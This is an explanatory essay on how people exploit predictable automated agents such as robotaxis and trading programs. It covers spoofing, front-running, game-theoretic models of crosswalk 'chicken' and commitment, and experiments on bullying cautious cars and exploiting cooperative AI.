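# How people exploit predictable automated agents, and what can be done about it

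## What it means to exploit a predictable machine

A rule-bound agent is a program or machine whose response to a given situation is fixed enough for outsiders to predict. Some trading programs and many self-driving cars are rule-bound agents. Someone exploits such an agent by acting on its predicted response to gain something at the expense of the agent, its owner or its users. Researchers in game theory, traffic engineering, finance, law and computer security have studied the problem, mostly separately. The clearest examples come from roads and stock markets.

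Riley Rojas, a driver in Austin, Texas, posted a video about meeting the driverless taxis of Waymo, a company that belongs to Google's parent, at stop signs. She goes first even when the Waymo got there before her. "I know that automatic car is gonna stop," she explained, in words that InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* quoted. (She may be relying on an older Waymo. The cars used to let everyone in, but according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) they have become pushier.)

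In the other example, two Norwegian day traders working separately, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, figured out how a pricing program at the US broker Timber Hill reacted to certain trades and made money from its reactions. A court convicted them of market manipulation in 2010, but Norway's Supreme Court later cleared them, as Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* reported.

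### What the two cases share

Both depend on a response that an outsider can learn. Rojas has presumably never seen Waymo's code, and she doesn't need to. Larsen called the trading program "fairly obvious," according to Information Age: "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves." Human drivers and traders have habits too, but these differ from person to person, and a driver seldom meets the same stranger twice. A fleet of robotaxis runs on shared software, so what someone learns from one car applies to the others. Some of this information is public. In *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio*, the City of San Antonio warns residents that a driverless car may stop if its sensors detect something odd, and asks them not to cut it off.

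The person also has to be able to trigger the response without risking much. Rojas loses nothing by going out of turn if the Waymo stops, but she crashes if it doesn't, so her move is low-risk only because the car is reliable. Saving a few seconds wouldn't be worth even a one-in-a-hundred chance of a collision. The traders had to put some money at risk, since they could only provoke the program by trading with it. It probably helped that, as AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing* mentions, the shares were thinly traded, so a small order could matter.

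Finally, the person who triggers the response gains from it. Rojas gains a few seconds, while the traders made roughly as much money as the first court fined them, according to Finextra's *Norwegian day traders convicted of breaking algo and manipulating prices*.

It is less clear whether exploitation requires people to know what they are doing. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, suggest two reasons why a driver might squeeze into a smaller space in front of a self-driving car than in front of a human driver. The driver may be counting on the car to give way, or the car's smooth, dependable braking may have unconsciously lowered the driver's sense of risk. Only the first driver is exploiting the car in the ordinary sense, but the car has to brake for both, and the two are hard to tell apart in a recording of the traffic.

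### Three forms

The simplest way to exploit a predictable machine is to take what it gives up when it follows a cautious rule, as Rojas does. On the road, this is called bullying, which means forcing an automated vehicle to give up its right of way by relying on its caution. The car correctly detects a human driver pulling out, and it is right to wait.

Feeding the rule a false signal is different, because the agent responds to something that isn't there. The standard example in markets is spoofing, in which a trader places orders they intend to cancel so that others misread supply or demand. An altered road sign that a car's camera misreads would be another example if someone stood to gain from the error. Better sensors or data can help against a false signal, but not against someone who exploits a car that sees correctly and yields.

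A person can also act ahead of a scheduled action. Suppose a fund must buy a certain share on a known date. Anyone who buys the day before can sell to the fund at a higher price. Traders call this front-running. The word often implies that a broker has betrayed a client, but the profit arises in the same way when the order is merely predictable and nobody has broken a duty. The person doesn't need to trigger the fund's purchase, only to buy before it.

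A real case can fit more than one of these forms. Larsen and Veiby could say that they took what the program offered, while the prosecutors saw them as manipulating a price. Three of the five Supreme Court judges sided with the traders.

Much of the trouble people cause for machines isn't exploitation in this sense. Someone who smashes a robotaxi's window isn't relying on a prediction about how it will drive. Protest is a closer case. People have immobilized robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods, which takes little effort and depends on the car responding predictably. But the protesters don't take the car's turn or its money. Whatever they gain comes from the attention the stranded car attracts.

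Automated agents also malfunction without anyone profiting from predicting their behavior. Waymo now operates in 15 US cities, and its cars keep running into situations for which they have no script, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). During a power outage in San Francisco, Waymos appeared to stop in intersections and live traffic lanes, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis because of how they handled closed freeway lanes and intersections under manual control, as Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. These failures annoyed or endangered people, and people could exploit a malfunction if they learned what triggers it and found a use for it.

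### Order books and spoofing

An exchange keeps unaccepted offers in an order book, a list of buy and sell orders, each with a price and a quantity. If the highest buy order for a share is at 9.99 and the lowest sell order is at 10.01, no trade happens until someone accepts the other side's price. Meanwhile, people add and withdraw orders, and traders react to these changes in real time, as *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) notes.

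A program can treat the book as a forecast. Let B be the number of shares that people are offering to buy near the current price and S the number they are offering to sell. A simple measure of the balance is

(B − S) / (B + S)

which runs from −1 (only sellers) to +1 (only buyers). With 500 shares on each side it comes to 0. If more buyers arrive and B rises to 4,500, it comes to 4,000 / 5,000, or 0.8. A program that follows this measure now expects the price to go up, so it buys, or it raises the price at which it is willing to sell. This is a perfectly reasonable thing to do as long as the 4,500 shares reflect people who want to buy.

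The spoofer breaks that link by placing orders they have no wish to trade on. These orders move the measure, the programs respond, and the spoofer takes the other side at the better price. *Spoofing and Layering*, a law-journal article, explains that this works because many traders base their strategies on perceived supply and demand, and their responses are often automated and almost simultaneous. When Byrd (2022) simulated a market with a spoofer in *Learning Not to Spoof*, the losers were the programs that predicted short-term prices from the order book. Byrd points out that public market data are anonymous, so these programs can't tell whether two orders came from the same trader.

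Honest traders often cancel orders too, so cancelling alone can't be the offense, and US law looks to intent. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it unlawful on futures exchanges to bid or offer while intending to cancel before the order executes. In guidance published in the Federal Register, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2013), which regulates those exchanges, rejected industry requests to require that the trader also meant to manipulate the price, but it said that recklessness is not enough. Courts have also treated spoofing as fraud. In *United States v. Gregg Smith* (2025), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the convictions of three precious-metals traders. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Seventh Circuit upholds convictions of former precious metal traders* (2025), the court reasoned that spoofing deceives the market into believing that orders reflect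 genuine supply and demand.

### Why a self-driving car gives way

The planning software in a self-driving car compares possible paths and picks one, so its designers have to decide what matters most. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy did this with ranked rules. Each rule gives every path a score for how badly the path violates it, with zero for full compliance. When the rules form a single ranked list, the software compares two paths on the top rule and considers lower rules only if they tie. "Do not collide" outranks "do not cross the double line", so the car will cross the line to avoid a crash. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a planner with six rules for ordinary roads, with collision avoidance at the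 top and the car's speed limits, including a minimum speed, at the bottom. In one test scenario, the car gives up speed and stops.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out a safety model for Mobileye, a maker of driving technology. One of its five basic rules is "Right-of-way is given, not taken." Under this rule, a car with a green light must brake for another car stuck in the intersection if it has enough room to do so.

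At Rojas's stop sign, a car that strictly ranks avoiding collisions above saving time will wait, because going ahead risks a collision and waiting only means losing its turn. It would also wait if the delay were ten times as long, because under a strict ranking no amount of lost time is as bad as one collision. A human driver weighs delay against the risk, and at some point will honk and go.

In the Mobileye model, the car has to yield to someone without priority only if it still has room to stop, and a pedestrian who steps out too late against a red light is responsible for the result. Both published models are simpler than the software in any actual car. Censi and colleagues say that their examples are not the exact specification nuTonomy uses, and neither document describes Waymo's.

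### Why designers want predictability anyway

Even if a fixed rule invites people to take advantage of it, there are reasons to build one. The best worked-out reason concerns safety and testing, and it comes from the Mobileye paper. Human drivers in the United States cause a fatal accident about once in a million hours of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think that society will want machines to be a thousand times better, at one in a billion hours. Test driving is not a reliable way to show this. Suppose that a car's chance of a fatal accident is p per hour, and that the company tests it for 1/p hours. The chance of seeing no fatal accident is (1 − p) to the power 1/p, which the paper shows is at least e⁻², or about 14 percent. So a car that isn't safe enough has a fair chance of finishing the test without one. A billion hours at 30 miles an hour is also thirty billion miles, and the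 count would have to start over after any change to the planning software.

A fixed rule can avoid this problem because an engineer can reason about it mathematically. The paper proves that a car which brakes as its model requires whenever the distance ahead becomes unsafe will never hit the car in front, provided that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than the model assumes. The proof doesn't show that the sensors work, which has to be tested separately. But it applies to situations the car has never met, which no number of test miles can cover.

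Accountability is another reason to make machines predictable. "If an autonomous vehicle kills someone, we need to know the reason," Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write, and they doubt that a system developed purely from data can supply one. Censi and colleagues want a specification precise enough for a regulator to adopt, with priorities ideally set through public debate. Trust also matters, because other people on the road have to guess what the car will do next and can only cooperate with a machine whose usual behavior they know.

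None of this requires the car to be overly cautious. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues worry that overly defensive driving would confuse human drivers and block traffic. Their model has adjustable numbers that control how cautious the car is, such as how hard it should assume the vehicle in front might brake. If the assumed braking is infinitely hard, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which makes normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to set these numbers. That would be good for accountability, but it would also let anyone find out how much the car will give way.

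The case for predictability is weaker in trading, where a program's owner owes strangers no explanation of it and would rather they didn't understand it. But the owner still wants to test the program on past data and find out why it lost money on a given day, and both are much easier if it always responds to the same orders in the same way.

### Kinds of evidence

People can exploit such agents, but it is harder to establish how often they do and how much loss this causes. Game theory can predict what a self-interested person would do against a fixed rule, but not how many people behave that way. Experiments put real people opposite a cautious machine, usually for small stakes. For example, *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found "right-of-way bullying" in a simplified online driving task. Surveys record what drivers say, and road recordings show what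 they do but not why. Market studies can measure losses more precisely, though often in simulations. Court records contain a lot of evidence about motive but cover only people who were prosecuted. Security researchers can prove that a false signal works, but in tests where nobody gains from it. The newest evidence comes from trials of AI agents that buy, sell and bargain.

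## The game theory of being predictable

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A model gives each player a payoff for every combination of actions, with higher numbers for results that are better for that player. A player's best response is the action with the highest payoff, given what the other player will do. In an equilibrium, both players are choosing best responses to each other, so neither gains by switching alone. Such models can show when a driver gains by cutting off a robotaxi, and also that a player can sometimes gain from following a rule that everyone knows.

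### Chicken at the crosswalk

The best-known model of people taking advantage of self-driving cars comes from Millard-Ball (2018). *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* treats a crosswalk without a traffic signal as a game of chicken. Each side wants the other to yield, and both lose badly if neither does. The pedestrian can cross or wait, and the car can yield or go. Crossing right away saves the pedestrian a detour or a wait for a gap in the traffic, at some risk of injury or death.

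The payoffs here are made up for illustration and aren't Millard-Ball's. The pedestrian's payoff comes first in each cell, and the car's payoff stands for the interests of its passengers and its maker.

| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 1, 0 | −1,000, −1,000 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

The table has two equilibria in which nobody acts at random. Either the pedestrian crosses and the car yields, or the pedestrian waits and the car goes. On most streets today the pedestrian waits, even with the right of way. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), a short account of the model for planners, explains that pedestrians wait because they have far more to lose from a collision than drivers do, and because some drivers are drunk or not looking, even though few want to hit anyone.

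A self-driving car follows the law. Pedestrians who know this can cross "with impunity", as Millard-Ball puts it, provided the car can see them in time and has room to brake. He remarks that a good way to win at chicken is to behave like a sociopath who would rather die than swerve. A self-driving car can't do that, but pedestrians can come closer, because they only have to step into the street to make the car slow down. Cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane for the same reason. Self-driving cars might even cut in front of each other, each relying on the other to brake.

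Millard-Ball isn't especially upset about any of this. *Dear Reader*, an editorial, reports that he likes self-driving cars to the extent that they push cities toward being good places to walk and cycle. Planners could respond by making streets more pedestrian-oriented and moving drop-offs to the edges of busy commercial districts, or they could fence in the sidewalks, remove crosswalks and crack down on jaywalking to keep traffic moving. But the model is bad news for anyone selling the cars, since a car that always yields to pedestrians is slow in town. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes Millard-Ball comparing the passenger's experience to driving down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children." The passenger's lost time shouldn't all be counted as harm, because pedestrians gain that time, often by using a right of way that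 human drivers had been denying them.

### How much risk would deter people

The table can also show how reliable a car has to be before people take advantage of it. Let p be the chance that the car doesn't yield. Crossing then pays, on average,

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001p

and waiting pays 0. So crossing is the better choice whenever p is below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 percent. If the car always yields, p is zero and the pedestrian always crosses.

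The threshold depends heavily on the loss of 1,000 assigned to a collision, which is surely too low. If a payoff of 1 stands for ten seconds saved, 1,000 stands for 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. Hardly anyone would let a car hit them to save three hours. If the loss is ten million instead, the threshold falls to about one in ten million. So a tiny risk would deter a careful pedestrian, if the pedestrian knew about it and the risk were real.

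Having the car ignore pedestrians on rare occasions would deter people who calculate the risk, but it would also endanger those who step into the road without doing so. Under the payoffs in the table, suppose that a fleet meets 10,000 pedestrians a day and fails to yield one time in 500, which is above the threshold. Everyone who reasons correctly now waits. If 1 percent step out anyway, because they misjudged the car or didn't look, that is 100 people a day, and the fleet hits one of them about every five days. Most of the people hit would be children and distracted people who weren't trying to exploit the car.

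Thompson and Read (2019), in *Nothing to fear*, find it hard to see how a car that occasionally runs into people on purpose could be legally or morally acceptable. That seems right, but the idea keeps turning up in the theory. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road*, modeled a car negotiating step by step with another vehicle or a pedestrian. They found that if position is the only way to signal intent, optimal behavior on both sides must include some chance of letting a collision happen. They take this as a reason to give the car other ways of signaling. If the design has to include a threat, the car could threaten to delay the other person instead of endangering them, as in the punishment policy that researchers have tested on a one-lane bridge.

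### Adding human drivers and fines

*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) extends the crosswalk game to streets where only some of the cars drive themselves. In its first model, a cyclist can yield, get off and walk across, or ride across, and the oncoming vehicle can go or stop. The cyclist's payoff is −500 for riding into a collision and 20 for riding across while the vehicle stops. For the automated car, stopping is better than going whatever the cyclist does, so the cyclist rides.

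With a human driver, the model has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, meaning that each player chooses at random with set odds. The cyclist rides 14 times in 221, or about 6 percent of the time, and the driver fails to stop 7 times in 261, or about 3 percent, so roughly one encounter in 590 ends in a collision. No real street is that dangerous, and Michieli and Badia acknowledge that the values depend on the payoffs they chose. The trend is more believable than the values. As the share of automated cars goes up, collisions become rarer and cyclists ride out in front of cars more often.

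To stop cyclists from dominating the road, Michieli and Badia then add a fine of 15 for crossing without priority. In the new game the cyclist yields and the car goes, but the fine alone wouldn't have made the cyclist yield. It lowers the payoff for riding in front of a stopping car from 20 to 5, which is still more than the original payoff of 3 for yielding to such a car. The cyclist yields because Michieli and Badia also raised the payoff for yielding from 3 to 15, on the grounds that the rules now require it. They changed the car's payoffs too, so that going is better than stopping if the cyclist yields. The model therefore shows that cyclists will wait if they care enough about following the rules, not that a fine of this size would work. It also assumes that every offender pays.

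Their second model, of jaywalking, makes Millard-Ball's condition about braking distance explicit. The pedestrian moves first and compares the time needed to cross with the time the car needs to arrive. If there is enough time to cross, the pedestrian crosses and the car carries on. If there is enough time only when the car brakes, the pedestrian crosses and the car brakes. If braking wouldn't help, the pedestrian stays on the sidewalk. In a million simulated encounters, pedestrians crossed more often in front of automated cars than in front of human-driven ones. Some of this comes from the automated cars' faster reactions. But the simulation also has automated cars averaging 30 km/h and human drivers 50, so pedestrians may just be crossing in front of slower traffic.

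Michieli and Badia also let the human driver's reaction time vary, so that pedestrians sometimes expected a faster reaction than they got. This happened about 3 percent of the time, and 0.036 percent of the time it ended in an accident. That is below the 0.1 percent threshold from the simple example, so pedestrians with those payoffs might well accept the risk, and some would be wrong to trust the driver.

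### When a known rule is an advantage

So far the predictable player has lost. But losing isn't a general consequence of being predictable, and the standard counterexample needs only two players with two actions each. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses this game, in which Row picks a row, Column picks a column, and Row's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
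| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If they choose at the same time, Row should pick Up, which gives a higher payoff than Down whatever Column does (1 instead of 0, or 3 instead of 2). Column can work this out and picks Left, so Row gets 1.

Now suppose Row makes a commitment, which means fixing its policy in advance so that others see it and respond. If Row commits to Down, Column does better with Right, and Row gets 2. Row benefits from this commitment, even though Down is the worse action in every column, because it changes which column Column picks.

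Row can do even better by committing to odds. Say Row plays Up 49 percent of the time and Down 51 percent. Column gets 0.49 on average from Left and 0.51 from Right, so Column picks Right. Row then gets an average of 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the odds approach even, Row's payoff approaches 2.5.

In 2006, Conitzer and Sandholm published a general method for finding the best commitment. For each of the follower's actions, it finds the odds that give the leader the highest payoff while making that action a best response. In this game, let q be the chance of Up. For Column to pick Right, 1 − q has to be at least q, so q can be at most one half. Row then gets 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q, which is at most 2.5. For Column to pick Left, q has to be at least one half, and Row gets q, which is at most 1. The leader chooses the better of the two results. With more actions, each step becomes a linear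 program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved how far this goes. In a two-player game, the range of equilibrium payoffs open to a leader who can commit to any odds is at least as good as the range when both players choose at once. So the option to commit is never a disadvantage to a leader who uses it well. With three or more players, they found, most of their conclusions fail.

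The result depends on several other conditions, and machines satisfy some of them better than people do. The commitment has to be binding. If Row merely announced Down and Column believed it, Row would do better by switching to Up and collecting 3, and since Column can foresee this, the announcement achieves nothing. Software is good at being bound, because a car at a stop sign will do what its program dictates even if its passenger is in a hurry. (Its maker can still update the program, of course.)

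The follower also has to see the policy before acting. If the policy is a set of odds, the follower must see the odds but not the draw. If Column found out each time whether Row had drawn Up or Down, the mix would be worth no more to Row than committing to Down outright.

The follower also has to respond to the policy correctly. At exactly even odds, both columns are equally good for Column. Theorists usually assume that the follower then picks the option that is best for the leader, as *Pure or Unstable* (2026) does in its definition. But if Column picks Left, Row gets 0.5 instead of 2.5. The same drop happens if Column slightly misjudges the odds and picks Left. A sensible Row would shift the odds until Column clearly prefers Right, and accept, say, 2.4.

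A player who gains by committing can leave the other player worse off. Column gets 1 in the ordinary equilibrium and 1 if Row commits to Down, but only 0.51 if Row commits to the 49–51 mix. In *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016) worked out exactly when commitment leaves the follower worse off than in any equilibrium of the ordinary game, for games where each player has two actions.

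### Which rule the car is committed to

In Chicken, a player can gain by committing to a move. In the crosswalk table, a car committed to going would face pedestrians who wait, and would get 1, while a car committed to yielding gets 0. Both cars are perfectly predictable, but their payoffs differ because of what they predictably do. Conitzer makes the same point with rock-paper-scissors, where committing openly to Rock would be silly but committing to play each option a third of the time would be harmless.

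Nobody should build a car that is committed to going, for a selfish reason as well as the moral one. With the payoffs in the table, if a fraction e of pedestrians step out regardless, the car's average payoff for always going is 1 − 1,001e, which is the pedestrian's formula with the roles reversed. The advantage disappears if one pedestrian in 1,001 isn't paying attention. The theorem that commitment can't hurt assumes that the follower always makes the best response, which some pedestrians, such as toddlers, won't do.

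It also assumes that the leader can commit to anything. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* finds that a leader who can make only some commitments can end up with less than the worst they would get if both players moved at the same time. This seems to describe self-driving cars fairly well. A carmaker can credibly promise that its cars will brake for people, but it can't credibly promise that they won't, because the public wouldn't allow it and the engineers wouldn't do it.

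But there are many policies between these two. For example, a car could always brake for anyone in its path and still move off promptly when its turn comes at a stop sign. That rule would be just as easy to learn as the current one, and the car would give up its turn less often. How much less often depends on how many people pull out anyway, because the car would still have to let them go.

In a zero-sum game such as rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is always the other's loss, and even the best possible commitment leaves the player who makes it exactly as well off as secrecy would. Someone trading against a pricing program such as Timber Hill's is in nearly the same position, because the broker loses whatever the trader makes on the program's reactions. On the road, both sides want to avoid a crash, so each has some reason to tell the other what it will do.

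### Announcing a large trade

Finance has its own version of this dispute, about whether someone who has to make a large trade should keep it secret. The trader needn't be a computer program, but often follows a rule. For example, some investors use stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, and other traders can know this.

*Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models what happens when large traders learn that one of them has to sell. In the model, ordinary investors will hold more of the asset only at a lower price, so the price falls in proportion to the total amount the large traders sell to them. For example, suppose a share trades at $100 and the price moves one cent for every share that a large trader buys or sells. A fund that has to sell 1,000 shares would, if left alone, push the price down to $90 and get an average of $95 a share.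 If a rival sells 1,000 shares first, the rival gets that $95 average instead, and the fund has to sell as the price falls from $90 to $80, for an average of $85. The rival then buys back its shares as the price rises to $90, also at an average of $85. It ends up with as many shares as before and a $10,000 profit, while the fund receives $10,000 less than it would have by selling undisturbed.

This is front-running, and the rival only needs to know that the fund will sell even at a bad price. In other versions of the model, rivals cause the sale themselves by pushing the price down until a financially healthy trader gets into trouble.

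Brunnermeier and Pedersen found that predatory trading is worthwhile when the market is illiquid, meaning that large trades move the price a lot, and when the fund's position is large relative to what the other traders could buy. The price falls further when there are only a few predators, because when there are many, each expects the others to start buying back and so buys earlier. They therefore argue against very strict disclosure rules for funds, and suggest that if information comes out, it should reach as many traders as possible.

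Admati and Pfleiderer (1991), in *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium*, studied the opposite policy, in which a trader announces the size of an order beforehand. They found that this typically lowers the announcer's trading costs. One reason is that buyers normally fear that a big seller knows something bad about the company, so they will only buy at a discount. An announced sale by someone who simply needs cash removes that fear. The announcement also lets buyers have their money ready at the right time. The effect on other traders' costs is unclear.

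The two papers conflict less than it seems. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model includes a case where announcing is profitable because the other large traders have enough unused buying capacity and compete for the shares immediately. But they show that traders won't always keep that much capacity unused. Idle money earns nothing except in a crisis, so if there were always plenty of it, each trader would do better to invest more beforehand. In their equilibrium, some predatory trading has to happen when a large trader gets into difficulty.

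Schoeneborn and Schied (2007) reach a similar conclusion with a different approach in *Liquidation in the Face of Adversity*. In their model, competitors who know about a sale either buy from the seller or sell alongside them, depending on the market's liquidity, the number of competitors and how long they have to trade. So whether a seller should announce the sale or hide it depends on these conditions.

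Whether a rival gains by selling first also depends on how fast prices recover. If each sale lowers the price only briefly, a rival who sells first has little chance to buy back cheaply, and can earn more by buying from the seller during the dip. In *Liquidity, resiliency and market quality around predictable trades*, Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues (2016) found that in such a market even a strategic trader with no competitors improves the seller's proceeds. They also found no systematic predation in the regular trades of one large fund.

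When a seller announces a trade, other traders may compete to buy, which protects the seller. A cautious robotaxi has no such protection, because pedestrians don't compete to let it through a crosswalk. The car is worse off when a hundred pedestrians know it will stop than when ten do.

### What the crosswalk model takes for granted

The crosswalk model assumes that people know the car's rule. Thompson and Read expect them to learn it fast, as did Scientific American in an article about Millard-Ball's paper. People could plausibly learn quickly that these cars generally stop, but it is much harder to learn from experience that the risk is small enough. Someone who has crossed in front of n robotaxis without incident can be 95 percent confident that the chance of a failure is below about 3/n, so ruling out a chance of 0.1 percent would take around 3,000 crossings. Pedestrians instead rely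 on what they have heard about the cars, or watch whether the approaching car is slowing down, as they do with human drivers.

To exploit a predictable machine, people also have to recognize it. Michieli and Badia assume that they can, because self-driving cars will probably look different. That assumption matters a lot. If one human driver in fifty doesn't yield, automated cars always do, and a pedestrian can't tell which is which, then with the payoffs in the table it makes sense to cross only when more than 95 percent of the cars are automated. Below that, the risk of meeting a human driver who doesn't yield protects the automated cars too. This is an argument for making automated cars look ordinary, but people would then sometimes mistake a human-driven car for an automated one and step out in front of it. Thompson and Read worry about this period of mixed traffic, and their simulations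 suggest that crashes could even increase for a while because the two kinds of car behave differently.

Finally, the pedestrian in the table cares only about time and safety, while real people also care about being polite and about what others think of them. Someone who feels rude stepping in front of a car, and minds that more than losing time, will wait even for a car that always yields. This would protect a driverless car only if people feel they owe it the same courtesy as a human driver, and they may not. Other people might enjoy making a robot stop, and would cross even when they aren't in a hurry.

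## Experiments with cautious and cooperative machines

The crosswalk model predicts that people who know a car will always yield, and who care only about saving time, will make it yield. Several research groups have put people in roughly that position. An experimenter can change only what the machine does, or only what people believe about it, and so tell what causes the behavior. A limitation is that the participants usually can't get hurt.

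### The one-lane bridge

In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Matt Cooper and colleagues at Brown University paid people to drive a virtual car across a one-lane bridge while a virtual self-driving car approached from the other side. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs, and all were in the United States, so they knew similar traffic rules. One car always started noticeably closer to the bridge and had the right of way. Participants moved with the arrow keys and played 20 rounds, starting closer in half of them. Each round paid 13 cents, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to get across.

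For 18 participants, the car was always cautious. It waited if it was further from the bridge. If it was closer, it started to cross, but it backed off when the participant drove onto the bridge. The researchers counted a round as bullying if the participant forced the car off the bridge despite its right of way and finished first, or blocked it until the round ended after 26 seconds.

The other 37 participants met a car that behaved the same way until they bullied it. In the next round, it retaliated by driving onto the bridge and crawling across, so the participant had to wait. It then went back to being cautious, unless the participant had bullied it again.

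About 15 percent of the participants never bullied the car. Both groups had the same experience up to the first bullying, so leaving these people out doesn't bias the comparison. All 16 remaining participants with the cautious car bullied it again, compared with 17 of 31 with the retaliating car. If retaliation made no difference, the probability of a gap at least this large would be 0.0016.

More than half of the people who experienced the retaliation still tried to bully the car again, but most gave up after a few rounds, while people facing the cautious car bullied it many more times. The comparison may slightly overstate how well retaliation works, because the car was hard to bully in rounds when it was blocking the bridge.

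Blocking the bridge costs the car time too, so the researchers had to decide how long it should do so. They call their solution a Stackelberg punishment. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player makes the most profitable commitment it can, and the other player makes a best response. Let V_car and V_driver be what the two players earn from a given policy of the car's when the driver makes a best response to it. Without a punishment, the car would simply pick the policy with the highest V_car. In this game it would always take the bridge first, even when the participant was closer. A Stackelberg punishment adds a condition:

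maximize V_car, subject to V_driver ≤ θ

The car caps the driver's reward at θ and maximizes its own reward within that limit. The harshest punishment would be to block the bridge forever, but then the car would never get across either.

Cooper and colleagues set θ at 2 cents. A driver who takes 22 seconds to cross earns 13 − 11 = 2 cents, and the car causes this delay by blocking the bridge for 18 seconds before it finishes crossing. They calculated the policy for a simplified game with four positions for each car and at most ten decisions for each player. Even this game had a tree with 2.6 million nodes, so the method would need to be much more efficient to handle real traffic. In the simplified game, drivers earn about 12 cents if the car lets them go first and 10 cents if it crosses first at normal speed. Bullying the car therefore gains a driver about 2 cents, and the retaliation costs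 them at least 8 cents in the next round.

The lost money may not be what stopped people, because the retaliating car also honked while a participant was bullying it and all the way through the next round. The researchers added the horn because, without it, participants didn't understand the car's behavior. No group met a cautious car with a horn, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the honking from the effect of the delay. Cooper and colleagues think the delay mattered more, based on what participants wrote afterwards. One wrote that barging through earned a bit of extra cash, but that the gain "was quickly lost in the next round." That fits their explanation, though people aren't always good at knowing what changed their behavior.

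Participants who faced the cautious car mostly knew that they were being unfair. Only 32 percent described their own driving as fair, while 91 percent said the car drove fairly. In the retaliation group, 73 percent called their own driving fair. One person in the first group explained that the car was "completely submissive", so they did whatever helped them "win". That seems a reasonable attitude to a game in which nobody sits in the other car and the pay depends only on speed. The experiment shows that people will bully a cautious machine when nothing holds them back, but it can't show how many would do so on a real bridge.

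Participants usually needed a few rounds to learn that the car would back off. A failed attempt cost them only a few cents, whereas testing a real car is much riskier.

### Machines compared with people

The bridge game had no human opponents, so it doesn't show whether participants would have treated a person who always backed off any better. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compared how people treat humans and AI in nine experiments with nearly 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers. Each participant played one of five economic games with either an anonymous person or an AI programmed to cooperate about as often as people did in the same game.

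In the Trust game, the first player can end the game immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents, so a second player who cooperated gave up 60 cents.

Responders already knew that the other player had cooperated with them. They cooperated in return 75 percent of the time when that player was a person, but only 34 percent of the time when it was an AI. Starters treated people and AIs alike, since they had nobody to exploit at that stage.

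In the other games, the gap was smaller:

| Game | Participants | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (responders) | 403 in both roles | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 201 | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 204 | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 205 | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity (last move) | 326 in both roles | 43% | 22% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players choose at the same time. They get 70 points each if both cooperate and 30 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator gets 0. The Chicken game differs in that two defectors get 0 each and a lone cooperator gets 20, so, as at the crosswalk, it is better to yield to someone who won't yield.

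Karpus and colleagues found that participants expected AIs to cooperate about as often as people, but were more likely to take advantage of the AIs. They asked participants to predict what the other player would do because people might cooperate less with an AI if they expect it to be selfish. In the Chicken game, 67 percent expected a person to cooperate and 70 percent expected the AI to. Among participants who expected cooperation, 73 percent cooperated with a person but only 57 percent with the AI.

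Participants might also have wanted to beat the machine, and the stag hunt tests this. Both players get 100 points if they cooperate. A player who defects gets 50 whatever the other does, and a cooperator whose partner defects gets nothing. Defecting against a cooperator therefore beats them, but the defector gives up 50 points to do it. Few participants did this, and the difference between playing with people and playing with AIs was small enough to be chance. They exploited the AI to earn more points, not to get ahead of it.

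In the Trust game, a starter may cooperate out of self-interest, so a responder who takes everything isn't necessarily betraying a kindness. The researchers invented the Reciprocity game to rule out this excuse too. One player first chooses whether to trust the other, who can then take a risk with nothing extra to gain from it. If the first player trusts and the second takes the risk, the first decides whether to split four stars evenly or keep them all, with each star worth 50 cents. When the other player was a person, 21 of 49 split the stars, compared with 11 of 51 when it was an AI. Those who kept everything also felt significantly less guilty if the other player was an AI.

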